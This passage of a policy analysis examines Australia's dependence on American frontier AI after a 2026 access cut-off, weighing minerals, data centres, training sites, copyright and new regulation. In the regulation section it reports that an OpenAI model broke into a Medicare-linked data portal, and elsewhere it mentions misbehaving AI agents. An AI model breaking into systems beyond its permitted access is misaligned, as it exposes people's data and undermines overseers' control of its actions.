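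Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). He called the discovery new and valid but would not identify the algorithms, and he referred questions about its origin to the NSA. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office agreed with the American assessment and considered the danger neither imminent nor widespread, according to *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026).

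Whitehouse's account shows only that Britain received a briefing. Australia, Canada and New Zealand may well have received one too, because the Five Eyes partnership gives the NSA similar channels to them, but membership alone does not prove it. The account also does not show whether Japan, Germany or France heard anything before the public warning.

A government without a briefing can still take the main precaution of switching to newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI say their findings do not affect the American versions of these standards, and both plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027. But unless the government knows which algorithms are weak, it cannot tell which of its systems to replace first. It also has to plan for further surprises. On 30 November Anthropic had published separate research on a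 theoretical quantum attack against the newer cryptography. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) advises organisations to prepare for faster change in the field, which in practice means building systems whose algorithms they can replace quickly.

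## What Australia supplies to the AI industry and what it depends on

Australia lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 along with everyone else, and its Five Eyes membership did not exempt it. It relies on American companies for models, chips and most of its cloud computing. In return it can offer minerals, land, energy and a long military alliance. Merchant (2026) concludes in *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, a report for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, that none of these assets gives Australia enough bargaining power yet.

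### Models and chips

Most Australian users reach closed American models over the internet. Keeping weights in Australia gives some protection if access is suddenly cut off. A developer can copy a closed model onto a classified Australian network, but each new version must be transferred separately. Merchant calls the stored weights a "depreciating asset".

Open-weight models are a weaker fallback for Australia than for many countries. Merchant thinks security concerns rule out Chinese AI for the uses that matter most, which leaves Australia with American open models. Raschka estimates that the best American open model lags the closed models by twice as long as the best Chinese one. At METR's doubling time, that lag means the closed models could handle software tasks about 3.2 times as long as the best American open model could.

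Companies can also worsen Australia's terms without a government order. Developers that run short of compute may serve larger markets first, or raise prices once customers depend on them. Kim and Brown (2026) note in *AI in Australia's interests* that Microsoft raised some business software prices by up to 43 percent this year.

Australia makes no advanced AI chips, and Switaj and Ping contrast its underdeveloped chip industry with those of Taiwan and South Korea. American export rules currently favour Australian buyers, who generally need no licence, but Nvidia still decides how many chips to sell them. Merchant argues that an Australian-owned data centre would only replace dependence on an American cloud company with dependence on an American chip designer. Depending on the cloud company is riskier, though, because its service can end the day it withdraws access, while chips already delivered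 keep working after deliveries stop.

### What is in Australia and who controls it

Most investment in Australian data centres comes from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which control the chips and run the cloud services. Australian cloud companies such as AUCloud and Vault Cloud are far smaller, and none hosted a frontier model when Merchant wrote. Control can stay overseas even when an Australian company is a partner, as in the A$7 billion partnership between OpenAI and NEXTDC.

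| System | What is in Australia | Who controls the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' data centres | Land, buildings, power and chips | American companies own or control the chips and run the cloud |
| NEXTDC and OpenAI's site | A building that NEXTDC owns | OpenAI provides the models through Microsoft's cloud |
| GovAI, a platform for government agencies | Government data, under Australian security rules | Amazon and Microsoft provide the cloud |
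| Top Secret cloud, due in 2027 | Data centres and classified data | Amazon will run it |

Because American companies run these systems, the US government could order them to restrict a service even in Sydney. Australia also has jurisdiction over their local operations and could try to enforce its contracts, but Merchant sees no guarantee that it would win such a conflict.

The A$2 billion Top Secret cloud carries the greatest risk, because Australia has no other cloud platform at that classification. At a parliamentary hearing in September, the Defence Department's chief AI officer, Chris Crozier, rejected technology based offshore "where someone can have a bad day and turn it off", according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia* (2026). He wanted the computing, applications, data and decisions based in Australia. The Top Secret cloud could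 meet most of those requirements but would still depend on an American operator.

At the same hearing Abigail Bradshaw, who heads the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber intelligence agency, said the agency's access to the best models was "entirely reliant on digital connection with the United States". She wants American companies to host models in Australia. That would preserve the agency's access if an undersea cable failed, but a developer could still refuse to supply the next version. The Lowy Institute's *Why “Australian AIs only” is harder than it sounds* argues that marking a document for Australian eyes only does not settle who controls an AI capability built from it.

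### Merchant's three conditions

Merchant judges each asset by what the United States would lose without it. To give Australia leverage, an asset must be:

- **Critical:** other parts of the AI supply chain cannot function without it.
- **Hard to replace:** the United States cannot redesign the chain to avoid needing it.
- **Scarce:** Australia is the only or main source, and the United States cannot readily find or build another.

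| Asset | Critical | Hard to replace | Scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neodymium-praseodymium | Yes | Yes, in the near term | Yes, with 68% of projected supply outside China |
| Gallium | Yes | Yes, in the near term | Not yet, with 32%; a second plant would raise this to 55% |
| Data centres for inference | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sites for training | Yes | Yes | Potentially, if Australia builds them before its rivals |
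| Security testing of models | Yes | Yes | Only for classified work |

For countries less close to Washington, Merchant adds a credible threat to withhold the asset. She thinks such a threat would make no sense for Australia, whose assets are valuable partly because the United States trusts it to keep supplying them. She calls the alternative "cooperative leverage", in which Australia becomes too useful to neglect.

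However, the United States may receive the asset whether or not it gives Australia anything in return. South Korea is also a treaty ally, and its chokepoint in memory chips is stronger than any Australia has, yet the United States still threatened Korean memory makers with tariffs.

### Neodymium-praseodymium and gallium

China produces 98 percent of the world's primary gallium and is similarly dominant in rare earths. Merchant therefore measures Australia's share of the processed supply from outside China, because American buyers would need that supply if China stopped exporting. China banned gallium exports in December 2024 and widened its controls on other minerals in October 2025.

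Neodymium and praseodymium are rare earths used together in strong magnets, including those in data-centre equipment. Australia's 68 percent share of supply outside China is a projection for 2030 and assumes that every announced plant opens on time and runs at full capacity. China would still have 60 to 70 percent of world supply, so Australia's share of the world total would be 20 to 27 percent. The figure includes Australian-owned production abroad. Lynas, the largest Australian producer, does much of its refining in Malaysia, whose government could interrupt some of this supply.

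These magnets are probably less critical to AI than the table suggests. Data centres need few of them compared with electric cars and wind turbines, and AI companies could outbid most other buyers for the small amounts they use. A shortage would hurt carmakers and weapons manufacturers first.

Gallium will come from Wagerup in Western Australia, where the American company Alcoa refines alumina. Reuters' *Alcoa greenlights Australia gallium plant with US, Japan and domestic backing* (2026) reported the final investment decision in July, and construction began in August. In October 2025 the partners hoped to start production in 2026, but Merchant's projections are for 2028–29. Export Finance Australia, the government's export lender, expects the plant to produce 100 tonnes a year, about 10 percent of world demand. If those 100 tonnes are 32 percent of the supply mined and refined outside China,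 that entire supply would meet just under a third of world demand.

A second plant at Alcoa's Pinjarra refinery would have to produce about 160 tonnes a year to raise Australia's share to 55 percent. Alcoa has not committed to building it, and the refinery first needs approval for more mining at Huntly. Other countries are also looking for gallium. Hunt's *Alcoa flags gallium potential in study with Japanese partners* mentions possible projects in Canada and the United Arab Emirates. The US Energy Department has chosen Alcoa for a pilot project in Arkansas to recover gallium from refinery waste, according to *Alcoa Chosen for Critical Minerals Project in Saline County* (2026). If plants missing from Merchant's projection added another 100 tonnes, Australia's share would fall to about 45 percent even with the Pinjarra plant.

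The United States already has a claim on the first plant. Semiconductor Today's *US Department of War investing $174m in Alcoa’s alumina refinery* describes a US equity investment alongside Australia and Japan. *US, Australia to support Alcoa’s gallium plant development in Western Australia* reports that, under the partners' non-binding 2025 agreement, each would receive gallium in proportion to its investment. If the final contracts kept that term, Australia could not use the American share as leverage.

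Gallium is also more important to the Pentagon than to AI developers. Semiconductor Today lists its uses as radars, missile defence, sensors and satellites. AI processors are made of silicon, although data centres use gallium compounds in some optical links and power equipment.

### Data centres for inference

American hyperscalers have disclosed commitments of about US$36.2 billion in India, US$18.1 billion in Japan and US$16.5 billion in Australia, by Merchant's count. Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand also host large data centres, so a company that disliked Australia's terms could serve most Asian customers from another country.

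Anthropic has since signed its first Australian lease, for a planned 2.16-gigawatt campus in Queensland (Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Secures Huge Deal For Australia AI Data Centre*). The finished campus would have slightly more capacity than Colossus 2 and New Carlisle combined. At the cost per gigawatt of Stargate UAE or Colossus 2, it would cost US$65–82 billion, four or five times the hyperscalers' total for Australia.

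The campus is due to begin operating in 2027 but faces strong local opposition. The developer, Zerra DC, received 595 public submissions that opposed the project or asked for a delay, and only two that clearly supported it. A second problem is that on 20 November President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad (Information Age, *Australian data centre builds face Trump tax threat*, 2026). He had not yet discussed the idea with his officials, according to Mollman's *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (2026), and he did not say whether the tax would cover leased sites such as Anthropic's.

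Trump singled out Google's US$15 billion plan for Finland, which is almost as large as all the hyperscalers' commitments to Australia combined. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, replied that American companies have good reason to keep some infrastructure outside the United States in case of an attack or failure at home. That is a reason to build abroad, but not necessarily in Australia. Prins Ralston, who heads the Australian Computer Society, said that Australia has "a lease" rather than sovereignty if one press conference could cast doubt on its AI plans.

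### Sites for training

Merchant thinks training sites would give Australia more leverage because they require more power and trust. The compute used for frontier training doubles about every six months, and new data centres in Virginia wait four to seven years for a grid connection. Chatham House considers it plausible that energy will be the main limit on AI by 2030, even for the United States, and that energy may be middle powers' best source of leverage.

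Australia has plenty of land and some of the world's strongest sunlight. Its law also requires data-centre operators to report serious incidents and lets the government intervene, while American security standards are largely voluntary. Among the other Five Eyes countries, Britain has expensive electricity and little spare land, and New Zealand generates too little power. Canada is the closest rival, with hydroelectric power and a climate that reduces cooling costs. Not all Australian projects will run on renewables. The Northern Territory has set aside 185 hectares for an A$40 billion gas-fired AI precinct, according to the University of Sydney's *Australian Major Project Highlights* (2026).

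Suitable sites may be less scarce than Merchant hopes. The United States has already agreed to the Abu Dhabi campus, although the United Arab Emirates is outside the Five Eyes. American builders have also avoided slow grid connections by installing gas turbines, as at Colossus 2. The Strategist's *Data centres are Australia’s chance to shape AI’s future* (2026), published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, forecasts a shortage of chips over the next few years. During a shortage, new sites in Australia would take chips from sites elsewhere instead of adding to the world's compute, so a company could do without the Australian sites. The article still supports building them, but acknowledges that "Australia needs AI companies more than AI companies need Australia".

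Australian copyright law is the immediate obstacle because it has no broad exception that lets companies train AI on publicly available work. The Strategist argues that AI companies could easily afford licences but fear that paying in Australia would weaken their claim in American courts that such training is fair use. The government is consulting on changing the law.

Merchant expects that if a company built a training site in Australia, the cost of replacing it would tie the company to the country for decades. Land, power lines and buildings last that long, but a frontier developer replaces its chips every few years and could install the next ones elsewhere.

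### Security testing

At least ten governments have institutes that test AI models, so ordinary testing is already common. Australia's new AI Safety Institute has A$7.5 million a year, while Britain's has the equivalent of A$132 million. Merchant therefore recommends that Australia concentrate on classified tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats, which need cleared staff and intelligence about what adversaries can do. The Australian Signals Directorate would be the main asset, because it has been expanding its cyber capabilities since 2022 under REDSPICE, a ten-year programme worth A$9.9 billion.

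American companies would value such tests only if their own government could not provide them, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already works with American intelligence agencies. Britain's experience is also discouraging, since Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the British institute first. Bradshaw told the September hearing that ASD learns about misbehaving AI agents largely from the media and voluntary conversations with companies. ASD would need better information from developers before its tests could give Australia any leverage over them.

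### An assessment of 103 capabilities

The Tech Policy Design Institute, an Australian think tank, reaches a more cheerful conclusion. Tech Policy Design Institute's *Expanding AI Sovereignty to AI Agency* (2026) assesses the country in four steps:

1. Rate how mature each of 103 capabilities is.
2. Rate the country's control over it, its access through foreign partners, its choice of alternatives and the leverage it provides.
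3. Assess how scarce the capability is worldwide.
4. Combine these ratings into an "agency" score.

*Australia has high AI agency in eight capabilities* (Salivio, 2026) reports on a study to which more than 250 experts contributed. An earlier version had six layers, which the University of Oxford lists as infrastructure, data, models, skills, diffusion and governance. Australia scored very high in eight capabilities, high in 58, low in two, and between high and low in the other 35. The eight are critical minerals, computer vision, international influence, and five kinds of data: medical, geospatial, environmental, demographic and infrastructure. The study found that Australia has little competitive advantage in making AI chips or building frontier models.

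The institute prefers the term "agency", meaning a country's power to shape its AI future, because people often treat sovereignty as all or nothing. Nearly every country fails that standard, and it gives governments little guidance on what to do next. The institute still regards sovereignty as the underlying goal. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* also describes "AI agency" as a more practical term, and defines it as the ability to carry out choices in line with national interests.

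Australia rates high or very high in 64 percent of the capabilities, but some are far more important than others, and many depend on a good model. Hospitals with excellent medical data, for example, would get less from that data if they lost access to the best systems for analysing it. The institute published the assessment in June 2026, around the time of the order against Anthropic, but the ratings describe Australia in 2025, so those for access may already have been too high when they were published.

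Merchant and the institute agree that Australia should not try to build frontier models, but they disagree about its strengths. The institute treats critical minerals as one capability and rates it very high. Merchant examines each mineral separately and finds that Australia would account for only about 14 percent of the lithium refined outside China in 2030, against 62 percent for Chile and Argentina. Five of the eight top strengths the institute lists are types of data, which Merchant leaves out. Australian medical records are scarce, since no other country has them, but American developers have built frontier models without them, so the records would probably fail her first condition.

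The institute's method is more useful for deciding which domestic strengths to develop, because a capability can benefit Australians even if it doesn't matter to the US government. Merchant's method is better for negotiating access, where an asset's value depends on what the other side needs.

### What the alliance adds

A mineral buyer needs little more than reliable delivery. A company that puts an unreleased model's weights in another country also has to trust that country's courts, staff and security services. Merchant bases her case for Australia on three parts of its alliance with the United States:

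- **Five Eyes** gives the two governments secure channels for sharing classified warnings about threats to a data centre or dangerous abilities in a model.
- **Pine Gap**, a joint satellite intelligence base near Alice Springs, shows that the United States has trusted Australia with some of its most sensitive equipment for decades.
- **AUKUS**, a defence partnership with Britain and the United States best known for its plan for nuclear-powered submarines, led Washington to certify Australia's export controls as comparable to its own. Australia can therefore trade many defence goods with it without a licence.

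This helps most with training sites and classified testing, where few countries could compete, but it has not secured access to commercial models. The AUKUS exemption covers defence trade and did not spare Australia or Britain from the June order.

Pine Gap meets Merchant's three conditions better than any of Australia's AI assets, although it is not part of the AI supply chain. The United States highly values the intelligence it gathers there and could not easily find another site that is as remote, as well placed for satellites over Asia, and in as friendly a country. Threatening to close it would get Washington's attention, but would also destroy the trust that Australia's case for hosting American models depends on.

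## Australia's AI policy since 2025 and the dispute over it

In December 2025 the Australian government decided that existing laws were enough to manage AI. Eleven months later it promised a new regulator that could penalise frontier developers, while its officials were urging the same developers to train models in Australia. Regulating these developers can conflict with attracting them, and Australian analysts disagree about which should come first.

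### Talks with Washington and agreements with companies

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese met President Trump at the White House in October 2025. They signed a framework on critical minerals, reaffirmed AUKUS and agreed to negotiate a Technology Prosperity Deal, an agreement to cooperate on AI and other new technologies. Merchant takes this combination as a sign that minerals and defence led the United States to discuss technology with Australia. Britain, Japan and South Korea already have such deals with the United States, but Australia's was still unfinished when she wrote in August 2026.

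The National AI Plan followed in December 2025. It focused on getting businesses and agencies to use AI, and the government dropped an earlier proposal for mandatory guardrails on high-risk systems. Merchant objects that the plan assumes access to frontier models. The safety priorities that ministers added in July 2026 did not address that access. Fraser (2026) lists them as a digital duty of care, privacy reform, workplace safety, consumer protection and rules for automated government decisions, all of which concern how people use AI in Australia.

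The government announced its AI Safety Institute a few days before the plan. Ayres and Charlton's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* lists the institute's tasks as evaluating new AI capabilities, sharing information and supporting timely action on risks. The institute did not get a general manager until mid-2026.

Australia has also signed memoranda of understanding with two American companies, Anthropic and Microsoft. Anthropic's covers safety research, economic data and forecasts of infrastructure needs. Britain's agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI go further, because each company also commits to deploying AI within the British government. Microsoft promised Australia continued investment and became the first hyperscaler to accept the government's "Expectations" for data centres. The Expectations do not yet include any commitment on capacity, continuity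 or price for sensitive uses.

### From data-centre rules to a safety regulator

On 15 July 2026 Albanese announced mandatory Australian Standards for AI, though most of the rules in the government's release are for large data centres. Operators would have to underwrite new power supply, pay the full cost of their grid connection, cut consumption when the grid needs it and use water efficiently. Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026) explains that operators would have to put as much power into the grid as they take out. A site the size of Anthropic's planned Queensland campus could use 19 terawatt-hours a year, about 7 percent of the electricity Australia now generates.

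A new Office of AI in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet is drafting the standards. It also has the job of helping to "unlock AI training in Australia", according to the department's *Office of AI*, so the same officials write the rules and try to attract investors. Albanese's speech had a similar tension. He warned against "subcontracting our national sovereignty and security to the control of foreign monopolies" but also said the government was serious about attracting frontier AI investment, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*.

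Parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, *From patchwork to playbook*, 2026). At its hearing on 18 September, officials called for frontier developers to train models in Australia "as a matter of urgency" (Information Age, *'Matter of urgency'*, 2026). That month, OpenAI disclosed that in June one of its models had broken into a data portal linked to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

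The breach pushed the government towards regulating developers. On 10 November Albanese promised a regulator and a law covering every frontier AI company operating in Australia. Under the main duties listed in Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), companies must allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security throughout development and deployment, and report incidents quickly. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* also lists risk assessments and regular disclosure of safety frameworks. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach, though one only asks it to consider criminal penalties for the worst offenders.

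| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Terms on access to models |
|---|---|---|
| Critical minerals framework with the United States | Signed in October 2025 | None |
| Technology Prosperity Deal | Promised in October 2025, unfinished in August 2026 | Not settled |
| National AI Plan | Published in December 2025 | None |
| Memorandum with Anthropic | Signed | Cooperation on safety, without guaranteed access |
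| Memorandum with Microsoft | Signed | Continued investment in cloud and AI |
| Australian Standards for AI | Announced in July 2026, legislation expected in early 2027 | None so far |
| AI safety regulator | Announced in November 2026, needs legislation | Independent evaluation of models, but no right to use them |
| Frontier training in Australia | Government aim, held up by copyright law | Early access for security agencies, proposed but not adopted |

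The committee's final report of 24 November makes more than 40 recommendations. It supports training frontier AI models in Australia, with conditions on the companies and some computing capacity reserved for domestic use, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. None of the recommendations is law yet, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

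### Merchant's plan for managed dependence

Merchant thinks Australia will depend on the United States for frontier AI whatever it does, so it should negotiate the terms before a crisis. She wants access parity, and reliable American-run computing inside Australia for sensitive work. Her plan has three sets of negotiations:

1. **With the US government:** a Technology Prosperity Deal that makes frontier access a priority, exempts Australia from export controls on models and does not depend on unrelated trade talks.
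2. **With the AI developers:** the newest models at the same time as American customers, installation on classified networks, no unreasonable limits on government use, and a price ceiling for businesses.
3. **With the hyperscalers:** planning approval and grid access in return for commitments on capacity, continuity and price.

AUKUS offers a precedent for the exemption. Merchant also expects each public commitment to raise the political cost of cutting Australia off.

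Britain's experience suggests that this loss may be small. Britain had a Technology Prosperity Deal and agreements with all three developers, but the June order still applied to it. Washington had also tied the British deal to progress on other trade issues, which let it suspend the deal as punishment. Merchant therefore wants Australia's deal kept separate from other issues, but she cannot make Washington accept that or honour it afterwards. The export-control exemption is probably the most valuable item on her list. If it were written into American regulations, officials would have to revoke or override it before repeating the June order against Australians.

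Her plan also makes an exception to her rule against threatening to withhold anything, because the third negotiation only works if the government is willing to delay or refuse approvals when a company rejects its terms. Withholding a future approval from a company is much less provocative than cutting off minerals promised to an ally. Australia has clear legal authority over planning and grid connections, so this may be the most practical part of the plan, as long as the companies still want to build there.

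### Building domestic capability

Hendry (2026), in *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra*, reports that local companies and AI experts asked the government in October not to rely solely on American developers. They want the government to build domestic capability from the ground up and buy from Australian companies, even if that means bypassing free trade agreements.

This case does not require Australia to reach the frontier, because a country with its own engineers and computers can adapt models to local needs, check foreign suppliers' claims and keep essential services running through a dispute. Government contracts could give local companies the steady income they need to grow.

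The most detailed proposal, according to Merchant, would spend A$4.5–5 billion over five years on government-owned "AI factories". A$5 billion is about US$3.3 billion at recent exchange rates. If all of it were spent on computing at Colossus 2's price, it would buy the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100s, nearly three times what Mistral financed in March. That is enough to train a large model, but Merchant cites an estimate of around US$500 billion for frontier development, about 150 times the proposal's budget.

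She replies that a model below the frontier would be too weak to replace the best models during a cut-off, and unnecessary when Australia can import them. Her argument is convincing for cyber defence, but a hospital or tax office could get through a cut-off like June's with any competent model. That could be an American open-weight model running on public computers, so the argument for public computing is stronger than the argument for an Australian developer like Mistral.

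Some advocates hope instead for a new kind of AI that needs far less computing power. Merchant answers that better-funded developers would probably benefit from it too, and that it might mature only after other countries had gained most of the advantage from frontier AI.

### Conditions on entering the market

Since December 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. The Lowy Institute's *Australia wants to regulate AI the way it tamed social media* argues that governments can set conditions for AI companies too, because these companies are counting on growth in wealthy markets. This approach has a practical advantage over hosting because it reaches any company that sells in Australia, wherever it trains its models. The regulator that was promised in November would be a first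 version of this approach.

But Australia is a small market, with less than 2 percent of world output. The article concedes that a company might ignore one country's demands but would struggle to ignore a whole bloc's. A refusal to sell could also hurt Australia more than the company. When Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week in February 2021, in a dispute over payments to publishers, the government agreed to amend its bill before the news returned. Losing access to a frontier model would be more serious, for example for a bank's security team.

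Modest duties are unlikely to drive companies away. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee that his company would support mandatory reporting of incidents like the Medicare breach, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). A power to block a release would test companies' willingness to stay much more. American politicians might retaliate even against milder measures. *Why some US Republicans want to punish Australia over new charges* (Gao, 2026) describes calls for retaliation after Australia introduced new charges on large technology companies.

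### Chokepoints, a treaty and the cost of the alliance

Another Lowy Institute article focuses more on the danger of one country gaining too much power than on access. It argues that national laws can restrain AI companies, but no authority can enforce rules between states, so even a well-meaning country with vastly superior AI would make every other country's sovereignty "conditional". The article calls for "power dilution", in which Australia would use its minerals and renewable energy to gain a foothold in the supply chain, and work with other countries towards a global treaty to share the gains from AI.

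Merchant's plan does not address this danger, because Australia could have perfect access parity and still be vulnerable to a dominant United States. But to exploit a chokepoint, Australia would have to be willing to withhold something, and its minerals matter more to weapons makers than to AI developers. Australian policy is also moving away from using chokepoints. According to IANS's *India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced tech* (2026), the San Francisco Declaration, which Australia signed on 15 November, aims to diversify concentrated supply chains. Diversification protects members from China, but it also makes each member easier for the others to replace. A treaty would do little to dilute power unless the leading powers joined.

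Mark Beeson, an Australian scholar of international relations, argues that dependence on the alliance has already reduced Australia's influence. He and Richard Higgott argued in 2014 that middle powers often fail to use their potential influence because they put alliance commitments and security first. On this view, Merchant's rule against threats would continue an old mistake. An ally that never refuses Washington gives it little reason to offer better terms, and other governments may doubt that ally's independence when it proposes rules for AI.

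Recent events partly support Beeson's critique. Trump's threat to tax data centres abroad came five days after Australia signed the declaration. But countries that keep more distance from Washington have not clearly done better. The June order also affected France and India, and Brazil faces a chip licence requirement that Australia does not. The alliance has not stopped Australia from working with others. On 24 November it signed a joint statement with Singapore on developing AI and shaping its governance, according to Xinhua's *Australia, Singapore to deepen cooperation on AI, essential supplies* (2026). Nobody can observe what a more independent Australia would have gained, so the critique is easier to support as a warning than as a measure of what Australia has lost.

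### What hosting training would let Canberra decide

Officials at the September hearing gave different reasons for wanting American developers in Australia, and not all of those reasons require training models there. Bradshaw, of the Australian Signals Directorate, wants models that keep working if the connection to the United States fails. For that, Australia needs finished models and the chips to run them, but the models can be trained anywhere.

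Cameron Gifford, a deputy secretary in the prime minister's department, said the government wanted "access and influence" with companies that train models in Australia. For example, he said law enforcement would have "much easier discussions" with them about misuse that threatens lives. Such discussions would be useful, but they would not give the government authority over the companies' models.

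Bradshaw went further and suggested that companies might have to give the government early access to their newest models, so it could test them and propose safety improvements. The committee took up the idea in its October letter to Albanese, calling for early access for security agencies to be a condition of training in Australia. It also called for independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents.

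If Parliament adopted all of this, Australian agencies would learn about new models sooner and might persuade a company to fix a flaw, but they still could not choose what the company trained or stop it from releasing the result. A developer with sites in several countries could also avoid the condition by training its most sensitive model elsewhere. The November proposals do not have this gap, because they apply to all frontier companies operating in Australia. Most of the government's formal authority would therefore come from regulating the market.

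Hosting a training site would give the Australian government some physical control, since it could order the site to stop. But Merchant's case for Australia as a host depends on Americans trusting it not to use its jurisdiction against US interests. The more willing the government was to use that control, the less attractive Australia would be as a host. Companies will also want fixed terms before they spend billions on a site they cannot move, so Australia would need to have any condition on early access in place before construction.

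Hosting data centres also carries security risks. Information Age reported that Mike Burgess, head of the domestic intelligence agency ASIO, described them as "equal hype, opportunity, and threat" because foreign governments could interfere with them. Ralston, of the Australian Computer Society, complained that Australia was offering itself as America's backup when nobody had said what Australia's own backup was.

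### The price in copyright

Jenna Priestley, an official in the Attorney-General's Department, told the September hearing that copyright was the "key concern" of frontier AI companies. The government had repeatedly refused to create a copyright exemption for AI training. *Australia AI copyright fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by July, AI companies including Anthropic were offering billions of dollars in data centres in return for an exemption, and the governing Labor Party was divided. Anthropic was also reportedly offering a pool of money for content if Australia created a simple way to make deals with rights holders as a group (AdNews, *Copyright move unlikely in Office of AI announcement*, 2026).

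Albanese promised that month that no company should train AI on Australian creative work "without the artist's control". But Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) reported that documents that became public in September showed the government considering letting AI companies train on Australian material once they had signed deals with a substantial number of rights holders. An artist outside those deals might be paid but lose the power to refuse. Many creators want companies to make deals with every rights holder.

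Priestley's defence is that American developers already train on Australian work overseas, where its owners have little control and receive little payment. If the training happened in Australia, the government could set conditions on compensation. This is an advantage, but the conditions would apply only to training done in Australia, and a company that objected to the price could keep training abroad.

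APRA AMCOS, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, says no major AI platform has asked it for an Australian licence in four years. Its reply to the committee, *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence*, argues that the existing system already offers what the companies need. APRA AMCOS has a financial interest in that system, but if the companies have not asked for a licence, they have weak grounds for calling licensing unworkable. The companies' better argument is that a model needs material from millions of owners, most of whom APRA AMCOS does not represent.

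The committee recommended in November that companies pay creators and face penalties if they do not. Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026) reports that the opposition Coalition supports a change, so a bill could probably pass, but the music industry remains opposed. A former head of Australia's competition regulator prefers negotiated licences or court intervention and has warned of a constitutional challenge, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026). The challenge would likely rest on the constitution's requirement of "just terms" when Parliament takes property. *AI is learning from creators' work* (Bansal, 2026) reports that a large law firm is exploring a class action on behalf of creators.

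Creators would bear most of the losses from a change to copyright law, while the hoped-for gains in security and investment would go to the country as a whole. Developers have asked for this concession more clearly than any other. If Parliament grants it before they commit to early access or guaranteed supply, the government will have less to offer when it asks for those terms.

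## Plans for trading supplies and data centres for access to models

Australia may give AI developers the copyright change they want before getting any promise in return. Anton Leicht, who studies AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wants middle powers to agree on the terms of the exchange first. A developer that wanted a country's land, electricity and permits would have to guarantee that country access parity to its models. Davidson's plan for Forethought includes the same trade but also asks for American AI systems that would refuse to help the United States dominate other countries.

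### How Leicht's view of data centres changed

In February 2025 Leicht advised middle powers to specialise in bottlenecks rather than build frontier models. By bottlenecks he meant the things that will still limit AI's real-world effects once AI makes intelligence cheap. An AI may design a vaccine, for example, but someone has to manufacture it. His candidates included Dutch lithography, Japanese and South Korean robotics, German factories and data that developers cannot get elsewhere.

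He also argued on strategic grounds that AI multiplies the value of the industry a country already has, so an ally with factories becomes more useful as AI improves. Suppose the United States has 100 units of industrial capacity and its AI triples their value, while China has 150 units and weaker AI that doubles theirs. Both reach 300. An ally with 30 units that uses American AI raises the American side's total to 390. Washington then has a reason to share its models, unless it can cheaply build another 30 units at home. Leicht urged governments to negotiate early because he expected their terms to get worse.

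Data centres played a minor role in this plan. In *Datacenter Delusions*, Leicht found that most middle powers' projects in 2025 had no clear purpose. They were too small to train frontier models, and renting out the chips would be a poor business where power was expensive. He compared compute with oil, noting that a major producer in the 2010s controlled about 5 percent of world output. The United Arab Emirates might reach 5 to 10 percent of world compute, but the planned EU and French projects together would reach about 2 percent in early 2027.

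In *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* (July 2025), Leicht argued that a middle power's options depend on how Washington sees AI. If Washington treats AI like oil, a country with a good source of income can buy access. If Washington treats AI like a weapon, the country also has to be hard to replace and able to keep secrets to get access.

By February 2026 he was working out what an import contract should contain. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht separates three risks:

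- **Higher prices or worse service:** A country should use software that lets it switch between models.
- **Shortages:** A supplier may divert compute to other customers or to training, so a country should buy from several suppliers and have some compute at home.
- **A complete cut-off:** A country needs secure data centres for national security work, and perhaps a weaker allied developer such as Mistral to fall back on.

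Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview two months later. In *Cut Off* (May 2026), Leicht predicted that such rationing would become normal, because developers fear misuse and copying, lack the compute to serve everyone, and face a government that wants a say in who gets access. He proposed that allies offer data centres in exchange for access. This is consistent with his earlier objection, which was to data centres without a purpose or a reliable customer. By 2026 the developers were so short of compute that they could be the customers.

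### The argument against self-sufficiency

In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht describes how a rich country could fall behind while believing it was protecting itself. Its government tells public agencies to buy domestic AI and then adds rules against American products. Local companies, forced to use weaker models, lose business abroad and ask for protection too. People may still grow richer, but more slowly than people in countries with frontier AI. Their government also has less and less to offer those countries.

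Taiwan and South Korea protected their industries and later re-entered world markets successfully. Leicht thinks this worked because they were growing faster than the rest of the world. An ageing middle power that shut out frontier AI would probably grow more slowly, so reopening would become more painful each year.

His argument is strongest against rules that keep better models out. The duties Australia proposed in November would not force anyone to use a weaker model, though high compliance costs could delay a launch. The bigger problem is that his alternative asks countries to depend heavily on American suppliers, who he predicts will ration access. A country that followed this advice and still lost access would have neither the best models nor a domestic industry to replace them.

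### The American interest in these plans

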